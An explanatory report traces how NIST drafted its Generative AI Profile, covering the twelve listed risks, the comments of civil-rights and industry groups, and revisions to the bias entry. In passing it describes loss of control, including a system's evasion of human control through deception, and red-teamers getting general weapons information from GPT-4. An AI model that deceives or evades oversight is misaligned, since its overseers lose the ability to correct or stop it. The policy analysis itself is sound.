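# The drafting of NIST's Generative AI Profile: civil-rights, national-security and loss-of-control risks in one US document

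## What is NIST's Generative AI Profile, and how was it written?

The Generative AI Profile is a US government guide to managing the risks of generative AI, which is AI that produces text, images, audio, video or code. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it on 26 July 2024 as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1). It defines twelve risks and lists many steps organisations can take against them. President Biden had asked for such a document in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 (the 2023 order), which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

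NIST is part of the Department of Commerce and works mainly on measurement and technical standards. Reuters' *US to launch working group on generative AI, address its risks* (2023) describes it as a "nonregulatory" agency, meaning that it cannot fine a company or keep a product off the market. The profile is therefore voluntary, though some of its advice overlaps with existing legal duties. The first step it lists is to follow applicable laws, including those on privacy and copyright, which bind companies regardless of the profile.

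### The framework underneath

The profile supplements the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a guide for AI of every kind that NIST released in January 2023. The AI RMF, also voluntary, divides risk management into four functions. *Govern* covers an organisation's policies, roles and lines of responsibility. *Map* means identifying the risks a system poses in the setting where people will use it, and *measure* means testing and tracking those risks. *Manage* covers what the organisation does about them, including its response when something goes wrong.

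Each function has categories and subcategories, and each subcategory describes a desirable outcome in one sentence. Under Govern 1.1, for example, an organisation understands, manages and documents the legal requirements that apply to its AI.

The AI RMF also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should be safe, valid and reliable, "fair with harmful bias managed", and secure and resilient. It should also be explainable and interpretable, accountable and transparent, and "privacy-enhanced", meaning that it protects personal information. In the profile, NIST links each risk to some of these characteristics. For example, it links weapons information to safety and explainability, and harmful bias to fairness and reliability.

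NIST defines a "profile" as an application of the AI RMF's functions, categories and subcategories to a particular setting, application or technology. This one is "cross-sectoral" because a bank, a hospital and a software company may all use the same language model. NIST wrote suggested actions under subcategories of the AI RMF and gave each one a code and tags for the risks it addresses. For example, GV-1.3-007, the seventh action under Govern 1.3, is to devise a plan for halting the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. It is tagged with weapons information, information security and information integrity. The final text contains more than 200 such actions, according to *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2024). NIST does not expect any organisation to carry out all of them, since some apply only to model developers and others only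 to organisations that deploy models.

### From working group to final text

Work on the profile began before the 2023 order. On 22 June 2023, NIST (2023) announced a Generative AI Public Working Group, open to volunteers with technical expertise from companies and the public sector who signed up by 9 July. The group's short-term job was a generative AI profile of the AI RMF, which participants could choose to help write. NIST also wanted its help with testing, including at the 2023 DEF CON hacking conference, and later with finding good uses for generative AI in fields such as health and climate. By April 2024 the group had more than 2,500 members, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024).

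Four months after the group's launch, Biden (2023), in *Executive Order 14110*, gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to issue guidelines for safe and trustworthy AI through the director of NIST. The item that concerns the profile, section 4.1(a)(i)(A), covers only "developing a companion resource to the AI Risk Management Framework" for generative AI. Biden named no risks there. Two items later, he singled out cybersecurity and biosecurity, but for a separate initiative on evaluating what AI systems can do. He therefore left NIST to choose the profile's risks, within the order's general principles.

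The working group already had a profile on its agenda, so the order seems to have supplied a deadline and a legal basis more than the idea. This fits NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which described the profile as developed "in part" to fulfil the order.

NIST next published a request for information on 21 December 2023 in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, asking the public for help with several of its tasks under the order. It then combined the responses with the working group's output to produce the draft, as it explained on another web page, *Generative AI* (2023).

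NIST posted that draft, the initial *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) for generative AI, on 29 April 2024, along with three other documents it had prepared under the order. The formal notice by NIST (2024) appeared in the Federal Register on 7 May and set a comment deadline of 11:59 p.m. on 2 June. Commenters had 34 days from the posting, or 26 from the notice.

NIST invited comments on three matters in particular: which terms to put in a glossary, whether to sort the twelve risks into groups (such as technical failures, misuse by people and effects on society), and whether to combine or shorten some of the actions. It did not ask whether these were the right twelve risks, but many commenters addressed that too. In the final text, NIST addressed grouping only in a footnote, which gives one possible way to sort the risks, based partly on a British-led scientific report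 on AI safety.

NIST's editorial review board approved the final text on 25 July 2024, 53 days after the comment deadline, and NIST released it the next day. Counting 270 days from 30 October 2023 gives exactly that date, 26 July, and the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the release as falling on the "270-day mark". Miller called the rollout "down-to-the-wire". (Miller also dates the first draft to January 2023, which looks like a confusion with the AI RMF itself.)

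### The people and their remit

NIST credits eight people by name in the final text. Elham Tabassi, Reva Schwartz, Kamie Roberts, Martin Stanley, Patrick Hall, Chloe Autio and Shomik Jain were also named in the April draft, and Jesse Dunietz was added in the final text. NIST describes them as "NIST staff and guest researchers" and does not indicate who wrote what. Its publication record lists the same eight as authors, so a formal citation is Autio, Schwartz and colleagues (2024). Schwartz and Stanley also helped lead the working group. When NIST launched the group in 2023, Schwartz was NIST's principal investigator for AI bias and Tabassi was an associate director for emerging technologies.

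The working group did not have a free hand. NIST limited its focus to four "primary considerations":

- *Governance*: the policies, roles and oversight with which an organisation controls its use of generative AI, including what it buys from other companies.
- *Content provenance*: ways to record where a piece of content came from and who altered it, for example by watermarks or by data attached to the file.
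- *Pre-deployment testing*: checks before release, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. NIST warned that laboratory tests and exams written for humans may reveal little about how a system behaves in real use.
- *Incident disclosure*: reporting and sharing what went wrong. NIST noted that no formal channels existed for this, only public databases, some of which choose their cases by the amount of press coverage.

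Because of this limit, NIST explained, the suggested actions mainly address these four topics, and whole subcategories of the AI RMF have no actions. The limit is easier to see in the actions than in the list of risks, because a focus on governance or testing doesn't rule out any particular danger. Still, a group that spends its time on watermarks and incident reports will probably think of some dangers sooner than others. NIST also describes the four topics slightly inconsistently, as a boundary on the group's work in the introduction and as themes it drew from the group's discussions in the appendix.

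It is harder to establish how much the group decided. In the draft, NIST called its process "consensus-driven" and said, just before listing the twelve risks, that the working group had "likewise identified" them. Neither phrase appears in the introduction to the final text, where NIST writes only that the group gave input and informed its approach. NIST does not explain the change there. It may be simple editing, or a more careful description of a process in which a handful of people wrote the document with advice from thousands of volunteers.

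### The twelve risks

By "risk" NIST means a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. It confined the list to risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and for which some empirical evidence existed at the time of writing. In the final text they are, with a plain gloss of each:

1. **CBRN Information or Capabilities.** Easier access to knowledge or design skills for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and other dangerous materials.
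2. **Confabulation.** False statements that a system presents with confidence, better known as hallucinations.
3. **Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content.** Threats, incitement, hate speech and stereotypes, as well as advice to harm oneself or break the law.
4. **Data Privacy.** Leaks or unauthorised use of personal data, including cases in which a model works out private facts that nobody gave it.
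5. **Environmental Impacts.** Damage from the energy and other resources that training and running large models consume.
6. **Harmful Bias or Homogenization.** Discrimination, worse performance for some groups or languages, and output so uniform that errors and prejudices spread with it.
7. **Human-AI Configuration.** Unhealthy relations between people and systems: trusting the system too much or too little, taking it for a person, or growing attached to it.
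8. **Information Integrity.** Cheap mass production of content that blurs fact and fiction, whether by accident or as deliberate disinformation.
9. **Information Security.** Help for hackers, and new weak points in the AI systems themselves.
10. **Intellectual Property.** Copying of protected works, exposure of trade secrets, and plagiarism.
11. **Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content.** Above all, synthetic images of child sexual abuse and intimate images of adults who did not consent.
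12. **Value Chain and Component Integration.** Data, models and software from outside suppliers that the user of the finished system cannot trace or check.

Both the draft and the final text list the risks alphabetically, so CBRN's position at the top does not reflect a ranking.

The dispute over this list involves three kinds of concern. The civil-rights concern is that AI systems treat people worse, or work less well for them, because of race, sex, disability or another protected trait. It matters most where a system influences who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care.

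The national-security concern is that hostile people or states could use AI to do grave harm, for instance by building a biological weapon or breaking into a power grid. In these cases the system works as its user intends, so the danger comes from the user's goals.

Loss of control is the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. One possible cause is misalignment, where the system acts on objectives other than those its developers or users intended.

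All three risks appear in Biden's 2023 executive order. He made "equity and civil rights" one of its eight guiding principles and wrote that AI had already deepened discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare. National security and loss of control appear in his definition of a "dual-use foundation model", a large general-purpose model that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. He gave three examples: making CBRN weapons easier to obtain, enabling powerful cyber attacks, and "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. NIST quoted this definition in a footnote in both the draft and the final text, but both times stopped before the part about serious risks. NIST's own list of risks has entries for weapons (number 1), discrimination (6) and hacking (9), but not for loss of control.

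### Who commented on the draft

NIST (2024) published a list of the comments it received on the draft. It has 82 entries. NIST did not sort them, but a rough division by what each submitter mainly does looks like this:

| Group | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 40 | Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, American Bankers Association |
| Frontier-risk groups | 9 | Apollo Research, METR, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Future of Life Institute |
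| Civil-rights and public-interest groups | 7 | National Fair Housing Alliance, Electronic Privacy Information Center, Queer in AI |
| Universities and colleges | 6 | Stanford, UC Berkeley, Johns Hopkins |
| Other | 20 | 13 entries from individuals; Tennessee's attorney general with 13 other states |

Frontier-risk groups are organisations concerned mainly with severe harm from the most capable systems. Some classifications are debatable. Conjecture, an AI company, counts here as a frontier-risk group because of what it campaigns for, while OpenAI counts as industry. Companies and their associations sent about half of the entries, and the frontier-risk and civil-rights groups were few and about equal in number. Reclassifying a few doubtful cases would not change this overall pattern.

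The number of entries is a poor measure of weight, though. A trade association may write for hundreds of firms, the National Fair Housing Alliance filed jointly with the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, and one private individual appears twice. An entry such as "Stanford" does not identify the research group behind it.

The list also does not reliably show who stayed silent, though it is good evidence that those named on it commented. In its notice, NIST promised to post "relevant" comments received by the deadline on its own site and on regulations.gov, but it did not explain how it would judge relevance. It also listed four comments that arrived after the 2 June deadline, one of them on 26 June. Google and Anthropic are not on the list, but either could have commented through an association, answered the December 2023 request or taken part in the working group. NIST may also have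 received a comment from either company and not listed it.

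## How did algorithmic bias and weapons risks come to share one list?

Bias and weapons risks reached the profile by different routes. NIST had worked on bias in AI since at least 2021, and three of the people who did that work later helped write the profile. The concern with weapons seems to have come from outside NIST. Biden included it in his 2023 executive order, and seven months earlier OpenAI had reported that testers could get weapons information from its new model, GPT-4. NIST does not explain in the introduction to either version who proposed which risk, so this account relies on dates, names and citations.

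### NIST's earlier work on bias

In June 2021 NIST asked for public comment on *A Proposal for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, by Schwartz, Down and colleagues. Thirty-four organisations replied in a joint letter, according to FedScoop's *Civil rights organizations want nondiscrimination steps laid out in NIST’s AI guidance*. The signatories included two civil-rights groups, the NAACP and the Southern Poverty Law Center, but most worked on housing and consumer credit.

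One of the letter's twelve recommendations was to count discriminatory outcomes as *model risk*, a term that traditionally means the danger of losing money by relying on an inaccurate model. Under the traditional meaning, a profitable lending model carries little risk, even if it treats Black applicants worse than white ones. Michael Akinwumi of the National Fair Housing Alliance, which also commented on the profile in 2024, said that AI risk analysis should work "hand in hand with discrimination risk analysis". The groups also asked NIST to commit to civil-rights and consumer-protection law, and to hire civil-rights specialists.

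The revised version is NIST's *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also known as SP 1270. In it, NIST explains that bias in the statistical sense is an error that distorts results systematically, unlike random error, which evens out on average. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is biased in this sense. NIST found this meaning too narrow for AI because it "does not sufficiently encompass or communicate the full spectrum of risks".

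When it announced the publication, NIST explained that much bias comes from people and institutions, as well as from data and software. Suppose a company has rarely promoted women and trains a model on accurate records of its past decisions. The model could predict the company's decisions very well and still discriminate. Checking the software for errors would not reveal the problem, so NIST recommended also looking at the social factors behind a technology.

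In response to public comments, NIST also added a section on the legal context of bias. The addition fits the civil-rights groups' request for a commitment to the law, but other commenters may have wanted the same thing.

By January 2023 bias had a fixed place in the AI RMF, as the characteristic "fair with harmful bias managed". The profile applies the AI RMF to generative AI, so NIST would have had trouble leaving bias out. NIST also credits three people on the profile who had worked on the bias publication. Reva Schwartz is the first author of both versions, Elham Tabassi worked on the 2021 draft, and Patrick Hall worked on the final version, by Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues.

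Oddly, NIST did not cite SP 1270 in the bias section of its April 2024 draft and added the citation only in July. SP 1270 therefore better explains why bias was on the list than how the entry was first worded.

### How weapons came in

None of the AI RMF's seven characteristics mentions weapons. The closest is "safe", which could cover anything from a faulty medical device to a nerve agent. The most likely source of the specific concern with CBRN weapons is the 2023 order.

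Biden mentioned both civil rights and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons in his 2023 executive order on AI, but for different purposes. Civil rights were one of his principles for all AI. He wanted developers and users held to standards against "unlawful discrimination and abuse", including in the federal government and the justice system. He used CBRN weapons in his definition of a dual-use foundation model, as an example of the risks such a model could pose.

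NIST tied the draft closely to that definition in the first footnote, explaining that by generative AI it generally meant "generative dual-use foundation models". It left out the part of Biden's definition about serious risks, but the draft still covered a class of models that he had defined partly by their usefulness for weapons, so NIST could hardly omit CBRN. In July NIST widened the phrase to "generative foundation models" and described the dual-use kind as a subcategory, but it kept the weapons entry.

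The order may not have been the only source of the list, or even the first. The working group was already planning a profile when Biden signed the order. In April, NIST wrote that the group had "likewise identified" the twelve risks, meaning that the group agreed with the list. The word "likewise" doesn't show whether NIST proposed the risks and the group endorsed them, or the reverse. NIST also didn't say when the group identified the risks or whether it had raised CBRN before Biden did.

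The entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons probably also drew on developers' own tests. To support it, NIST's draft described an exercise in which red-teamers questioned GPT-4 about unconventional weapons. They obtained general information on common routes of proliferation, vulnerable targets and known biochemical compounds, and on equipment and companies that could help build a weapon. NIST added that making and using such a weapon would still take expertise and infrastructure. It removed the GPT-4 example in July, when it revised its account of the CBRN evidence.

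### A comparison with the GPT-4 system card

NIST took the example from the GPT-4 system card of March 2023. A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's risks and what it has done about them. This one forms part of OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), where the company introduces it as covering "bias, disinformation, over-reliance, privacy, cybersecurity, proliferation, and more". Each of the six named risks has a close counterpart in NIST's draft:

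| OpenAI's term | Closest entry in NIST's draft | Place in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization | 11 |
| Disinformation | Information Integrity | 7 |
| Over-reliance | Human-AI Configuration | 6 |
| Privacy | Data Privacy | 4 |
| Cybersecurity | Information Security | 8 |
| Proliferation | CBRN Information | 1 |

OpenAI's card also has the heading "risky emergent behaviors", for worrying tendencies that appear in a model without anyone deliberately training them into it. Neither version of NIST's list has such an entry. NIST's entries on the environment, intellectual property and the value chain have no counterpart in OpenAI's sentence, but that sentence ends with "and more", so their absence means little.

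The resemblance does not show that NIST copied the card. Two organisations studying the same kind of system and reading the same research will probably arrive at similar lists, and NIST cites the card for a finding about weapons, not as a template for its list. The documents also have different purposes. OpenAI was reporting on one model it had built, while NIST was advising organisations of every kind, many of which would buy a system and need to know what their suppliers had put into it. That may be why NIST's list includes an entry on the value chain.

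The card does show that OpenAI, a leading developer, had covered bias and weapons in one document more than a year before the draft and three months before NIST announced the working group. OpenAI could do so partly because it could test for both in the same way. The card describes asking experts in various fields to probe the model for harmful behaviour, and such experts can look for slurs as well as advice on pathogens.

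NIST treats red-teaming in much the same way in the final text. It defines the practice as a search for flaws such as "inaccurate, harmful, or discriminatory outputs" and describes different kinds of team. Specialists in medicine, biotechnology or cybersecurity can test what a model knows about their subject. Large groups of ordinary users bring experience that specialists may lack. NIST also advises organisations to recruit teams that are diverse in background and discipline.

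### An alphabetical list of unlike things

Harmful bias and CBRN risks are very different. NIST says that risks vary by the stage at which they arise, their scope, their source and their time scale. Harmful bias often comes from a model's design or training data, and it can build up over thousands of ordinary decisions. A CBRN attack would begin with a person who wants to do harm, and the damage could come all at once.

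The two risks also differ in scope. NIST warns of "algorithmic monocultures", in which many organisations rely on one model and therefore make the same mistakes. If ten lenders use one model and it wrongly rejects an applicant, all ten may turn her down, so the bias affects a whole market. The danger from weapons information does not depend on such wide use, because a single malicious user could be enough to cause harm.

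NIST defines risk as a combination of likelihood and consequences, so in principle a common but limited harm can be compared with a rare catastrophe. That comparison requires estimates of both quantities, but NIST gives none for any of the twelve risks, and it describes the science of measuring AI and its safety as "generally immature". It leaves each organisation to prioritise its efforts by likelihood and severity, and one of its suggested actions is to maintain an up-to-date hierarchy of risks.

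The entries name different kinds of things. NIST says that it labelled each risk by its outcome, object or source, so some are risks "to" something and others are risks "of" or "from" something. Data Privacy, for example, names what is in danger, Confabulation names what goes wrong, and Value Chain and Component Integration names a possible source of harm. This helps explain why the entries overlap. A system that invents a criminal record for a real person involves confabulation, privacy and perhaps harmful bias.

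The list is alphabetical, and CBRN would still come first if NIST had written out "chemical". Bias was eleventh in April, when NIST called the entry "Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization". It rose to sixth in July because NIST renamed it "Harmful Bias or Homogenization" and moved hateful content to another entry. The other eleven risks stayed in the same order. If NIST had called the entry "Bias and Homogenization", it would have come before CBRN. The move from eleventh to sixth is therefore not evidence that bias had gained in importance.

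In the final text, NIST also assigned CBRN and harmful bias entirely different characteristics of trustworthy AI. It listed "safe" for ten of the twelve risks, all except harmful bias and intellectual property.

The list includes both bias and weapons, but here NIST keeps fairness and safety apart. That separation is debatable for bias, because a diagnostic system that works badly for one group of patients can injure them. NIST is also not very consistent about it, since it links hateful content to safety and security but not to fairness, even though its definition of that risk includes stereotyping.

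### Whether to sort the risks

In its optional footnote on sorting, NIST used the three groups about which it had asked commenters in the draft. The terms in brackets are its alternative names for them:

- **Technical or model risks (malfunction):** harmful bias and homogenization; confabulation; value chain and component integration; data privacy; dangerous or violent recommendations.
- **Misuse by humans (malicious use):** CBRN information or capabilities; data privacy; human-AI configuration; obscene, degrading or abusive content; information integrity; information security.
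- **Ecosystem or societal risks (systemic risks):** data privacy; environmental impacts; intellectual property.

This way of sorting separates bias from weapons. It groups bias with hallucinations as malfunctions, and weapons with hacking and deepfakes as misuse. Such a division would have been useful to many readers. A hospital that buys a chatbot, for example, has a strong interest in malfunctions but may have little ability to assess whether the underlying model could help a terrorist.

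The groups also overlap, as NIST concedes, and Data Privacy appears in all three. Harmful bias could easily appear in all three as well. A landlord might misuse a system by deliberately screening out tenants of one race, and NIST treats algorithmic monoculture as an ecosystem-level risk.

NIST does not seem to have finished the footnote carefully. The footnote uses the April name "Dangerous or Violent Recommendations" for an entry that NIST had since renamed. It also lists Human-AI Configuration under malicious use, which is strange because by July NIST defined that risk as people trusting a system too much or too little, treating it as human or growing attached to it. The April definition did include "abuse, misuse, and unsafe repurposing by humans", so NIST probably sorted the risks as they stood in April and did not recheck the result.

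NIST gives no reason for keeping the single list. Overlaps between the risks may have discouraged it from grouping them, or commenters may have disagreed about the groups. NIST left readers to group and rank the risks themselves.

### What the two risks share in practice

In its suggested actions, NIST asks organisations to deal with bias and weapons together. The clearest example is GV-3.2-001, which NIST tags with only two risks, CBRN and harmful bias. Under this action, organisations adopt policies for independent evaluation of their generative AI, matching the type and thoroughness of each evaluation to the risks they have identified.

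Suppose a company follows this advice for its language model. For harmful bias, it could bring in outsiders to compare how well the model works for different demographic groups, as NIST suggests in another action. For CBRN, it would need evaluators who understand weapons, and NIST elsewhere suggests involving national-security professionals where a system may raise such risks. The company would then have two teams with different skills and tests under one policy. NIST's only guidance on dividing a limited budget between them is the word "proportional".

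A second action shows that the remedies can differ too. In MS-2.6-002, which has six tags, NIST suggests checking training data for seven kinds of problem, including harmful bias and CBRN information. Elsewhere, NIST advises removing CBRN information from training data where appropriate. Bias is harder to delete because it may come from what the data lack, such as enough text in a minority dialect. NIST therefore tells organisations to check whether data are complete, representative and balanced. It also lists the filtering of hate speech from training data as a possible source of bias to examine, perhaps because a crude filter also discards what members of a targeted group write about themselves.

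The tag counts below show roughly how much of NIST's advice concerns each risk. They cover every action in the final text's tables and use the tags NIST printed beside each one. An action with both tags counts in both columns and again in the last column. The CBRN column includes two actions that NIST tagged with a slightly different name, "CBRN Information and Capability".

| AI RMF function | Actions | Tagged CBRN | Tagged harmful bias | Tagged both |
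|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 58 | 13 | 12 | 3 |
| Map | 39 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Measure | 72 | 9 | 24 | 6 |
| Manage | 43 | 5 | 12 | 2 |
| **Total** | **212** | **31** | **57** | **14** |

Harmful bias has nearly twice as many tags as CBRN, and more than half of the difference comes from the Measure function. The older framework, the AI RMF, partly explains this. It has a subcategory for evaluating fairness and bias, Measure 2.11, and NIST wrote five actions under it, all tagged with harmful bias. None of the subcategories in the profile is about weapons, so NIST had to fit its CBRN advice under headings such as safety, risk tolerance and oversight. Thirteen actions are tagged only with harmful bias, but every action tagged with CBRN is also tagged with another risk.

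Of the 14 actions with both tags, five are about planning, running or assessing red-teaming and other ways of getting structured feedback from people outside the development team. This was part of the working group's remit on testing, and it was the method OpenAI had used for both risks.

The number of tags a risk has is a poor guide to its importance. Information Integrity has the most, more than 70, largely because the group's assignment included content provenance, while Environmental Impacts has four. A plan to halt the development of a dangerous system and a record of the instructions given to red-teamers each count as one action.

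NIST was not always careful with the tags. A step on backing up data and model weights has only the harmful bias tag. Another step names offensive cyber capabilities in its text but lacks the information security tag. A few disputed tags would not close a gap of 26, but they make small differences, such as 13 against 12 under Govern, meaningless.

In April, NIST suggested that organisations set clear acceptable-use policies to deal with illegal uses of generative AI, but it did not tag this action with any risks. In July it kept the sentence word for word, as GV-1.4-002, and added four tags. Three of them, CBRN, obscene content and data privacy, are on the list of twelve risks. The fourth, "Civil Rights violations", is not the name of any risk in either version, so the count above excludes it.

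## What did civil-rights and public-interest groups ask for, and what did they get?

Civil-rights and public-interest groups got a clearer definition of bias that names discrimination, but less detailed advice on what to do about it. They also asked NIST to organise the profile differently, but NIST mostly kept its own arrangement. Public Knowledge, a group that works on technology and copyright policy, asked NIST to cut a remark about journalism, and the remark does not appear in the final text. That is the closest match between a request and a change, though it has little to do with civil rights.

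Some groups responded in February 2024 to NIST's request for information, early enough to influence the draft. Others commented on the draft in May and June.

### Requests before the draft

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a nonprofit that works on civil rights and civil liberties, accepted that generative AI can raise different risks but argued that it belongs under the same risk management as other AI. It worried that businesses would focus on the dangers of chatbots, which were getting the publicity, without first building the basics, such as records of the AI systems they run and staff able to judge them. It cited a KPMG survey in which only 19% of organisations felt they had enough in-house expertise for robust AI risk management.

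The group argued that a program built only to screen résumés may carry a high risk of employment discrimination and a low risk of encouraging self-harm, while a general-purpose model could cause either harm. The model's developer usually cannot know how other companies will use or modify it. The group therefore wanted NIST to study real uses of generative AI and to help organisations match each possible harm with remedies, as part of their general AI governance.

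It got part of this, though perhaps not because it asked. Biden had already ordered a companion to the AI RMF, so NIST was going to build on its general framework anyway. In July NIST tied the two documents more closely by linking each risk to the AI RMF's characteristics, which the draft's descriptions had not done. But NIST still limited the list to risks that generative AI creates or worsens, so an organisation that reads only the profile gets an incomplete picture of AI risk.

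The Center for Democracy & Technology also warned against ranking risks mainly by the number of people they could harm. A fault that affects speakers of a small language would then always rank near the bottom, and groups that already get little attention would get even less. NIST did not add this warning to the final text's advice on setting priorities.

The Center for American Progress (2024), a think tank in Washington, also responded on 2 February. It expected legislation to be slow and saw the profile as a useful first step, though it did not think voluntary guidance could replace regulation. A draft policy by the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, listed 22 kinds of use, including law enforcement and critical infrastructure, in which agencies should presume AI to be "safety-impacting" or "rights-impacting". The think tank asked NIST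 to adopt these two categories and the list, and to write specific safeguards for each kind of use.

Organising the profile by use, as the think tank proposed, would have let a police department look up law enforcement and find the relevant safeguards. In NIST's version, the department has to work out which of the twelve risks matter for policing. The think tank's plan would have been much less helpful to developers of general-purpose models, who often don't know who will use their models or for what. NIST wanted guidance that would work across sectors, which may be why it didn't organise the profile by use.

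The Center for American Progress asked NIST to build in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 White House statement of five principles that include protection from algorithmic discrimination. NIST kept to the AI RMF's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI instead. The think tank also wanted NIST to treat elections as a top priority, since more than two billion people were due to vote in 2024 and New Hampshire voters had already received calls faking President Biden's voice. NIST covers deepfakes and disinformation, but its description of the risk does not mention elections. Its example is a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market.

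### Comments on the draft

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC, took up a similar theme in June. According to the summary by EPIC (2024), it recommended that NIST treat the risks of generative AI as extensions of the risks in the AI RMF and of the harms in EPIC's own research. It reasoned that many of the same precautions work for both. A company that collects less personal data, for instance, reduces the privacy risk of a chatbot and of an older prediction system alike. (In September EPIC (2024) also commented on NIST's separate guidance on the misuse of AI.)

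EPIC proposed adding one risk to the list, data degradation. As more of the internet consists of AI output, developers who collect text and images from it will increasingly train new models on the output of old ones, and the data will get worse. NIST did not add a thirteenth risk, but its draft already covered much of this under the name "model collapse", in the entry on bias and homogenization. There, NIST warned that models trained on generated data can lose the outliers, the rare cases at the edges of a dataset. The passage is still in the final July text, but it did not come from EPIC's request, since it was already in the draft.

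EPIC and Public Knowledge also agreed that NIST should be franker about the limits of watermarks and labels for AI-generated content, one of the working group's four topics. In *Comments of Public Knowledge*, Garcia (2024) pointed out that NIST had stated those limits well in a separate draft on synthetic content, and asked it to bring the same caution into the profile. He added that tracking data can expose private information about the person who made an image, especially when the user cannot see or remove the data.

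Three more comments came from groups concerned with discrimination. The Data & Society Research Institute sent the earliest comment from any organisation on NIST's list, dated 23 May. The National Fair Housing Alliance and the National Community Reinvestment Coalition followed on 31 May, and Queer in AI, a network of queer AI researchers, on 2 June. The list gives only names and dates, so a change that would have suited these groups is weak evidence of their influence.

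In one such change, NIST added in July that intimate images made without consent disproportionately affect women and sexual minorities, and it linked this risk to fairness. Queer in AI might well have welcomed that, and so might Serena Oduro, a policy analyst at Data & Society. In *Without Accounting for Bias and Discrimination, AI Safety Standards Will Fall Short*, Oduro (2024) argued that such images cannot be understood apart from violence against women. But NIST also cites published research in this passage, and its staff could have found that research without a comment pointing them to it.

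### How NIST rewrote the bias risk

The table compares the two versions of the bias entry, using the short definition and the longer description that comes later in each document.

| | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization | Harmful Bias or Homogenization |
| Hateful and stereotyping content | Part of the definition | Moved to Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content |
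| Bias inherited from society | Not in the definition | "historical, societal, and systemic biases" |
| Unequal performance | Worse results for some groups and for languages other than English | Differences between groups or languages that lead to discrimination, more bias or false assumptions about performance |
| Groups underrepresented in pictures of professionals | Women | Women, racial minorities and people with disabilities |
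| Effect of overly uniform output | Lower quality | Errors, badly founded decisions and more bias |

NIST's April draft had combined two different problems in one entry: that a chatbot might produce slurs, and that it might work badly for some of the people who depend on it. Readers looking for advice on bias found advice on both. The draft tagged a policy against synthetic child sexual abuse material with "Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization", although such a policy does nothing for an applicant whom a hiring system treats unfairly.

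In July NIST moved the material on slurs elsewhere and focused the entry more on decisions and their results. It warned that unequal performance can contribute to "discriminatory decision-making", and it named race, gender and disability as grounds of bias, where the draft had named only race. It also mentioned dialects for the first time. NIST added that image generators have trouble avoiding stereotypes even when a user specifically asks for something else, so a careful user cannot always correct the model's bias by rewording the request.

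NIST now groups hateful content with threats and advice on self-harm, and describes it partly as a safety problem because it may encourage violence. It also refers readers back to its discussion of bias for "representational harms", which come from how words or pictures portray a group. These differ from "allocative harms", where people lose out on something such as a job or a loan.

NIST added discrimination to the definition but cut some of the mentions that the draft had made elsewhere. In the draft, NIST wrote that widely used models could be "singular points of failure of discrimination or exclusion". In July it kept the warning about single points of failure but dropped the last four words. In the privacy section, it changed "discriminatory decisions" about a person to "adverse decisions" that lead to representational or allocative harms. It also removed a remark that model collapse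 threatens specific groups, and another about the unfair distribution of the benefits of AI. A word count could make the final text look either stronger or weaker on civil rights. The definition probably matters most, since more people will read it than the twelve descriptions behind it.

NIST does not explain why it rewrote the entry. Comments from civil-rights groups are one plausible reason, and NIST's own earlier publication on bias, SP 1270, is another. The people who worked on both documents would already have known, without outside comments, that bias can be systemic.

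### Worse than no AI, or worse than another group?

The new definition came with a footnote about what counts as harm. NIST explains that harming a person means leaving them worse off than in some baseline situation. When a system is accused of treating two groups differently, people may disagree about the right baseline, and so about whether the difference is a harm. NIST therefore chose to highlight cases in which someone is worse off than they would have been with no AI system. It writes that the outcome in such a case is "unambiguously a harm of the system".

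In an invented example, a clinic receives 100 urgent messages from English-speaking patients and 100 from Spanish-speaking patients. The clinic can rely on its staff or one of two AI systems to recognise that the messages are urgent.

| Who reads the messages | Urgent messages recognised, English | Urgent messages recognised, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 80 | 80 |
| System A | 95 | 85 |
| System B | 75 | 75 |

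Compared with having no AI, System A is better for both groups and System B is worse for both. But System A has a gap of ten messages between the groups and System B has none, so a clinic that judged only by the gap would choose System B and miss 30 more urgent messages in total.

This is a good argument for NIST's baseline, which doesn't penalise a system for helping one group more than another when it helps both. The baseline also lets people agree that System B does harm without first agreeing on a theory of fairness, which is useful in a voluntary guide that NIST wanted many kinds of organisation to use.

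Now suppose few of the staff read Spanish, so they recognise 80 of the English messages but only 60 of the Spanish ones. The clinic trains a new system on their past decisions, and it recognises the same numbers. Compared with having no AI, the system has harmed neither group. Yet Spanish-speaking patients are still more likely to have an emergency overlooked, and the problem may now be harder to notice because a computer is making the decisions. Comparing the two groups would reveal this gap at once, but NIST's baseline misses it because it doesn't count inequality that existed before the system.

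Civil-rights groups have asked NIST for comparisons between groups of people at least since the profile came out. In a letter of 31 March 2026, published by the National Fair Housing Alliance (2026), a coalition commented on later NIST guidance about automated tests of language models. It wanted tests of AI for high-stakes uses to look for both *disparate treatment* and *disparate impact*. It described disparate treatment as different outputs for identical inputs across legally protected groups. Disparate impact generally means that a rule or system disadvantages one group even though it applies equally to everyone. Neither test depends on what would have happened without AI, which is useful because a company can run its system on two groups today but may have no record of how well its staff did before.

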